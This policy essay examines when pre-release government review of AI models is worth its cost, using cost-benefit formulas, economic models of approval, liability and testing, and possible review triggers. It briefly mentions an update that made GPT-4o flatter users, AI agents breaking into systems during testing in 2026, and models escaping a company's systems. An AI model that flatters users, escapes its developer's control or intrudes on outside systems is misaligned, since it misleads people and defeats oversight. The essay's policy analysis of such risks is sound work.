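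Suppose a new assistant has a 5% chance of a fault that would do $2 billion of harm, and a review has a 50% chance of finding it. The review takes 20 days, each day of delay costs $1 million in lost benefits, and the reviewers cost another $1 million, for a total of $21 million. If withdrawal after release would prevent none of the harm (*r* = 0), the review saves an expected $50 million, more than twice its cost. If withdrawal would prevent 90% of the harm, the review saves an expected $5 million, about a quarter of its cost. The review breaks even if withdrawal would prevent 58% of the harm (*r* = 0.58).

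The value of *r* depends on how soon someone notices the fault and whether anyone can then undo the release. It was high for the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users, because users noticed within days and the company could replace the update. It would be lower for a fault that slowly harms a few isolated people, even if the model ran on the same servers, and it is close to zero for downloaded weights.

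Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, model a similar problem, in which a regulator learns how much an activity affects other people only after it starts, when undoing it is costly. They work out when the regulator should promise never to reconsider its decision. Such a promise may suit a merger, since two companies that have combined their factories can't easily separate. It would make little sense for a hosted chatbot, which its developer can switch off in minutes.

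The formula can also help set the length of a review. With these numbers and *r* = 0, each percentage point added to *d* is worth $1 million, so another day of testing pays only if it raises the chance of finding the fault by at least one point. With *r* = 0.9, the extra day would have to add at least ten points. Testers probably find the obvious faults first, though some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were found only after two months.

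The formula is least useful for the worst disasters. If *H* is $1 trillion and *r* is zero, the same $21 million review is worth its cost whenever *p* is above about 1 in 24,000. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic that precisely, so the decision to review depends on whether officials think the danger is real at all. Tests of a model's abilities can make that judgment less arbitrary, because a model that can't help a novice grow a virus is much less worrying than one that can.

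### False alarms

A review can also flag a system that has no serious fault. Suppose reviewers wrongly flag 10% of sound systems, and each false alarm costs $100 million in further delay and needless changes. That adds an expected $9.5 million to the cost of the review (0.95 × 0.1 × $100 million), for a total of $30.5 million, and lowers the break-even *r* from 58% to 39%. If each false alarm cost $300 million, the total would be $49.5 million, and the review would barely be worth its cost even if nobody could undo the harm.

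Most alarms would be false, too. Of 1,000 systems like this one, 50 would have the fault, and the reviewers would find it in 25. They would also flag 95 of the 950 systems without the fault, so about four in five alarms would be false. A second, independent test with the same error rates would cut the 95 false alarms to about ten, but it would also clear about half of the 25 faulty systems. How much a second test helps therefore depends on *H*. For a fault that might kill thousands of people, officials should probably accept the false alarms.

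Narrower restrictions would make each false alarm less disruptive, and they would have spared most of Fable 5's users. Under the FRONTIER Act, the bill pending in the U.S. House of Representatives, an emergency order could be limited to particular users, purposes or means of access, or apply only while a specified safeguard is missing. The order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and describe any fix that could end the danger.

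### A model of approval, withdrawal and liability

The formula treats *p* as fixed, but a developer that expects a review, a recall or a lawsuit may test its system more. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models such responses for risky products in general, including drugs and aircraft.

In the model, a product is either good or bad for society, and at first nobody knows which. The firm pays for tests before release, and everyone sees the results, which gradually raise or lower the estimated chance that the product is good. After release, people learn more by using it, at no direct cost, but a bad product harms society in the meantime. The best policy has three cutoffs. For example, the firm might abandon a product if the chance that it is good falls to 20%, release it if the chance reaches 80%, and withdraw it if later evidence lowers the chance to 40%.

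Without regulation, the firm would release the product immediately and never withdraw it, because it earns the same whether the product is good or bad. Making the firm pay for all the harm solves this problem completely if the firm also collects all the benefit, but often the firm collects only part of it. Suppose a model that finds flaws in open-source software would bring society $100 million a month if it is good and cost society $60 million a month if it is bad, with even odds. Society would gain $20 million a month on average. But most people use the repaired software for free, so the developer would earn only $20 million a month from a good model. If it had to bear the full $60 million loss from a bad one, it would expect to lose $20 million a month and would keep a model worth releasing off the market.

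The best combination of rules therefore depends on how much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay the firm. If none does, full liability is enough. If a little does, the regulator should use the ideal cutoffs for approval and withdrawal and add partial liability, which keeps the firm from spending too long on products it should abandon. If a lot does, there should be no liability, and both cutoffs should be more lenient than the ideal, so that the firm doesn't give up too early on products that would help everyone.

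Applied to AI, this would mean relying mainly on lawsuits for a companion app whose benefits go to its subscribers, and on a lenient regulator for a model that protects software everyone uses. The second recommendation is risky because a model that finds flaws for defenders also finds them for attackers. Henry and colleagues assume that harm builds up steadily and stops when the firm withdraws the product. They also consider harm that comes in a single accident, after which liability no longer makes the firm withdraw because the damage is done, so the regulator has to force the withdrawal.

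The model also assumes that test results are honest and public, and that the regulator wants what is best for society. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that real regulators may lack expertise or serve the industry. They note that their prediction of lenient approval fits American practice with aircraft, where one manufacturer approved 90% of the design decisions for its own planes. This fit shows that the model can describe what regulators do, but it is weak evidence that they should do it. Regulators took 394 days from the first flight to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed, in Indonesia and Ethiopia.

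### A model of mandatory testing

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) presents a model specifically for AI. A developer chooses how novel to make its system, and the more novel the system, the less certain anyone is about the harm it might do to other people. The developer can release the system to everyone at once or try it on a small group first to learn how harmful it is.

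In this model, developers still build systems that are too risky if the only rule is that they need approval. Liability alone is enough only if the developer can pay for all the harm. When testing costs little, combining mandatory tests with liability comes close to the best possible outcome, even if the developer has limited money.

A new version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) reaches a different conclusion. In this version, developers are more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society, and the regulator can't tell how optimistic each one is. An optimistic developer expects to pay little in damages, so liability doesn't deter it enough, however much money it has. A tax on expected harm doesn't work either, because the right tax depends on what the developer believes, and the developer could pay less by pretending to be pessimistic.

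The best policy in the new version is mandatory testing followed by approval. If the risk seems low enough, the regulator allows a full release. Otherwise it limits the number of users, waits for the results, and then approves the system or orders the developer to withdraw it.

As an invented example, suppose 100 million people might eventually use a system, and finding out whether it is safe would be worth $1 per person, or $100 million. Each test user adds $100 of expected net harm. In the model, the chance that a test gives the answer rises quickly at first as users are added, then more slowly. Here it is the square root of the number of test users divided by a million, so a test with a million users would certainly give the answer, and one with 250,000 would have a 50% chance. The best test has 250,000 users, because it brings $50 million of expected value for $25 million of expected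 harm. A developer that counted only half the harm would choose a million users, and the test would then do $100 million of expected harm, as much as the answer is worth.

If nobody can reverse a release (*r* = 0 in the cost-benefit test), there is no point in a public trial. The regulator should then allow the system if its expected benefits outweigh its expected harms, and forbid it otherwise.

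The 2026 model measures success by society's estimate of the risks, which the regulator shares, so it assumes the regulator is right. If real officials were too pessimistic, the same policy would hold back useful systems. The model also has only one developer and one country. Its biggest limitation for AI is the assumption that ordinary use reveals the harm. A trial with 250,000 users would probably show that a chatbot upsets people, but it might include nobody who wants to build a weapon. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as a real example of a trial release, but Anthropic selected its partners partly because they were unlikely to misuse its AI model, so their experience is poor evidence of what criminals would do with it.

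Changing one assumption switched the recommendation from liability to approval, so neither version is strong evidence for a particular law. But the 2026 version and the model by Henry and colleagues both support making permission conditional on what happens among early users, at least when the developer can still withdraw the system.

### Six possible triggers

Both models leave open how a regulator would choose which systems to review. Reviewing all of them would cost far more than it saved, so a law needs a trigger that officials can observe and developers can't easily avoid.

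The release of any AI system is easy to observe, but using it as the trigger would send thousands of harmless products to review. The FRONTIER Act requires only a public report when a frontier model is released, which is much less burdensome than a review.

*Computing power* is also easy to check, even before training starts. The U.S. House bill counts the computing used for later fine-tuning toward the total, so a developer couldn't stay below the threshold by splitting the work. Officials would have to reconsider the threshold at least every two years, taking into account better algorithms and chips. But better algorithms let a smaller training run produce an equally dangerous model, which is a reason to lower the threshold, and the bill does not allow officials to lower it. California's SB 53 combines a threshold for models with one for developers, to spare smaller companies, as the Carnegie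 Endowment (2025) explains.

*Tested ability* is closer to the danger, and the National Security Agency's threshold for hacking is based on it. However, a developer won't find an ability it doesn't look for. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists testing timelines as a common feature of developers' own policies, with tests before deployment, during training and after deployment as examples.

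Regulators could give a quick screening test to every model above a computing power threshold, then use the results to decide which models need a full review. Suppose 100 models a year cross the threshold. Full reviews of all of them, at $21 million each, would cost $2.1 billion. Screening each model for $200,000 and fully reviewing only the ten most worrying would cost $230 million. The saving is worthwhile only if the test rarely misses a dangerous model, so the test should be strict even if it produces more false alarms.

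A *substantial modification* can make an approved model dangerous. The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines it as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. This is close to circular, because a developer can't tell whether the rule applies without first knowing whether the change needs an assessment. Officials would have 180 days after the bill became law to write clearer criteria, and they would also have to settle whether retraining counts. The definition concerns changes in deployment, such as new features, new fine-tuning options and the release of weights. But elsewhere the bill mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alongside "other substantial modification", which suggests that they count too.

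The cost-benefit test suggests a better definition. A change should set off a review if it gives the model a new dangerous ability, lets many more people use a dangerous ability it already has, or makes the model harder to withdraw. Releasing the weights of a capable model would always qualify, because it brings *r* down to nearly zero.

*Missing safety documents* are easy to check for, because an official can see that a report is late without understanding the model. Under the House bill, a developer that released a frontier model without the required report could owe up to $1 million a day. A large developer would also need a current disclosure statement to operate a frontier model, but the statement mostly lists the developer's owners and contacts, and the fine for not having one is only $10,000 a day. This trigger would miss a dangerous model if its developer had filed all the required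 documents.

Still, penalizing missing evidence can make developers look for it. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that can spend its resources on developing a product or on investigating the product's harms, and a regulator that can act only after release. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, a firm that discovers a harm only gets fined, so it doesn't investigate. If the regulator can ban a product without proof of harm, investigating becomes worthwhile because the evidence may keep the product on the market. The drawback is that the regulator will sometimes ban products it should have allowed. The model is meant for products that firms can't easily change, such as asbestos. With software, officials could suspend a product until the evidence arrived, which would do less damage than a permanent ban.

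*An incident* triggers a review too late to help the first victims, but it can justify a review that wasn't worthwhile before. In the earlier example, a review of the hosted assistant with *r* = 0.9 would have saved only $5 million. If an accident raised the chance of a serious fault from 5% to 30%, the same review would save $30 million, more than its cost. The U.S. House bill would let officials order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, including after an incident or a substantial modification.

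### Three difficult cases

The table shows whether each trigger would lead to a review of a small change to a chatbot's tone, a new product labeled experimental, and a dangerous model that only its developer uses.

| Trigger | Minor chatbot update | Product labeled experimental | Dangerous internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any release | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computing power | Yes, if the model is large | Yes, if the model is large | Yes, if the model is large |
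| Tested ability | No | Only if it has the ability | Yes, if someone tests it |
| Substantial modification | No | Only if it changes an older model | Usually not |
| Missing safety documents | No, if no report is due | Yes, if a report is late | Only if the law requires internal reports |
| Incident | Only after something goes wrong | Only after something goes wrong | Yes, if the developer reports it |

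A minor update rarely justifies a government review. If it has a 0.1% chance of a fault that would do $50 million of harm, a review that catches half of such faults prevents at most $25,000 of expected harm, and only $2,500 if withdrawing the update would prevent 90% of the harm anyway. The OpenAI update that made ChatGPT flatter its users shows that a routine change can go badly wrong, but reviewing every update would be an expensive way to prevent that. A law could instead require developers to rerun their tests for known faults on each new version and keep the results.

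An "experimental" label shouldn't by itself decide whether a product is reviewed. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental while paying subscribers were using it. Developers would all use the label if it exempted products from review and avoid it if it triggered one. The decision should depend on how many people can use the product and whether the developer can cut off their access. Limiting a trial to 10,000 users instead of 100 million reduces most kinds of harm by a factor of 10,000, but not harm that needs only one malicious user.

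Internal models are the hardest case, because the triggers that are easiest to observe depend on a release. A thief could steal a model's weights, or the model could break out of the company's systems, before any customer had used it. California law covers a little more than release, though it leaves the review to the developer. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), a large developer's safety framework must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.

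### Harm before release

A review at release does not protect against harm during testing, such as the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in the summer of 2026. Ziosi and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious as models improve.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use their models. The office made the requests after it judged the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. It could open formal proceedings in December 2026, though the decision may slip into January, according to Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. These would be the first cases under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose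 models.

The outcome may depend on the Act's disputed research exemption. The exemption applies only before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover agents that ran on models already on sale.

The exemption has a good reason behind it, since regulators want developers to find out how well their models can hack, and a developer that needed approval for every such test would run fewer of them. But this doesn't justify exempting the consequences for outsiders. A law could let developers choose their experiments and still require them to contain dangerous tests and report every escape. The U.S. House bill partly does this by counting loss of control as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, whereas SB 53 requires an injury. Emergency orders under the House bill could also restrict internal use, but only in response to an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Hugging Face break-in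 probably fell well short of that.

### Whether to tie requirements to release dates

Some people who worry about internal models would rather not tie safety requirements to release dates. Developers are usually in a hurry before a launch, so they will probably rush any safety work that blocks it and do it badly. OpenAI's hurried week of tests on GPT-4o is an example. A rule that applies only at release may also lead people to think a model is safe as long as nobody outside the company can use it.

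The alternative is a regular schedule, such as a report every three months on all of a developer's models. Safety staff could then work at a steadier pace, and the reports would cover models that the developer never sells. An auditor could also check whether the developer has sensible rules for testing and follows them, instead of examining each model just before launch.

The usual reply is that a launch date gives a regulator leverage, because a company that can't sell its model until it has published a report will finish the report. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared weeks after the release, when no launch depended on it. With quarterly reports, a developer could release a model the day after one report and sell it for three months before the next, but customers need to know about a model's faults when they start using it. A minimum testing period would reduce the rush and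 keep the leverage.

Whether a three-month gap matters depends on how fast models improve. A quarterly schedule relies on results from an older model as evidence about a newer one. That is reasonable if progress is gradual and the developer's safeguards are strong enough for the models it expects to have in six months. If progress became three times as fast, perhaps because AI was doing most of the research, models would improve as much in three months as they used to in nine, and those safeguards would no longer be enough. Reports would then have to be at least monthly.

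Requiring a review before any internal use would close the gap, but it would make the rush worse. It would also be hard to apply, because staff may use many versions of a model during training. A narrower rule could cover internal models that are much more capable than anything the developer sells and that its staff have used for more than, say, two months.

A schedule and a release requirement can work together, as they would under the House bill. Another reason to cover internal use is that a developer might otherwise avoid review by keeping its most capable model to itself, where outsiders would know least about it.
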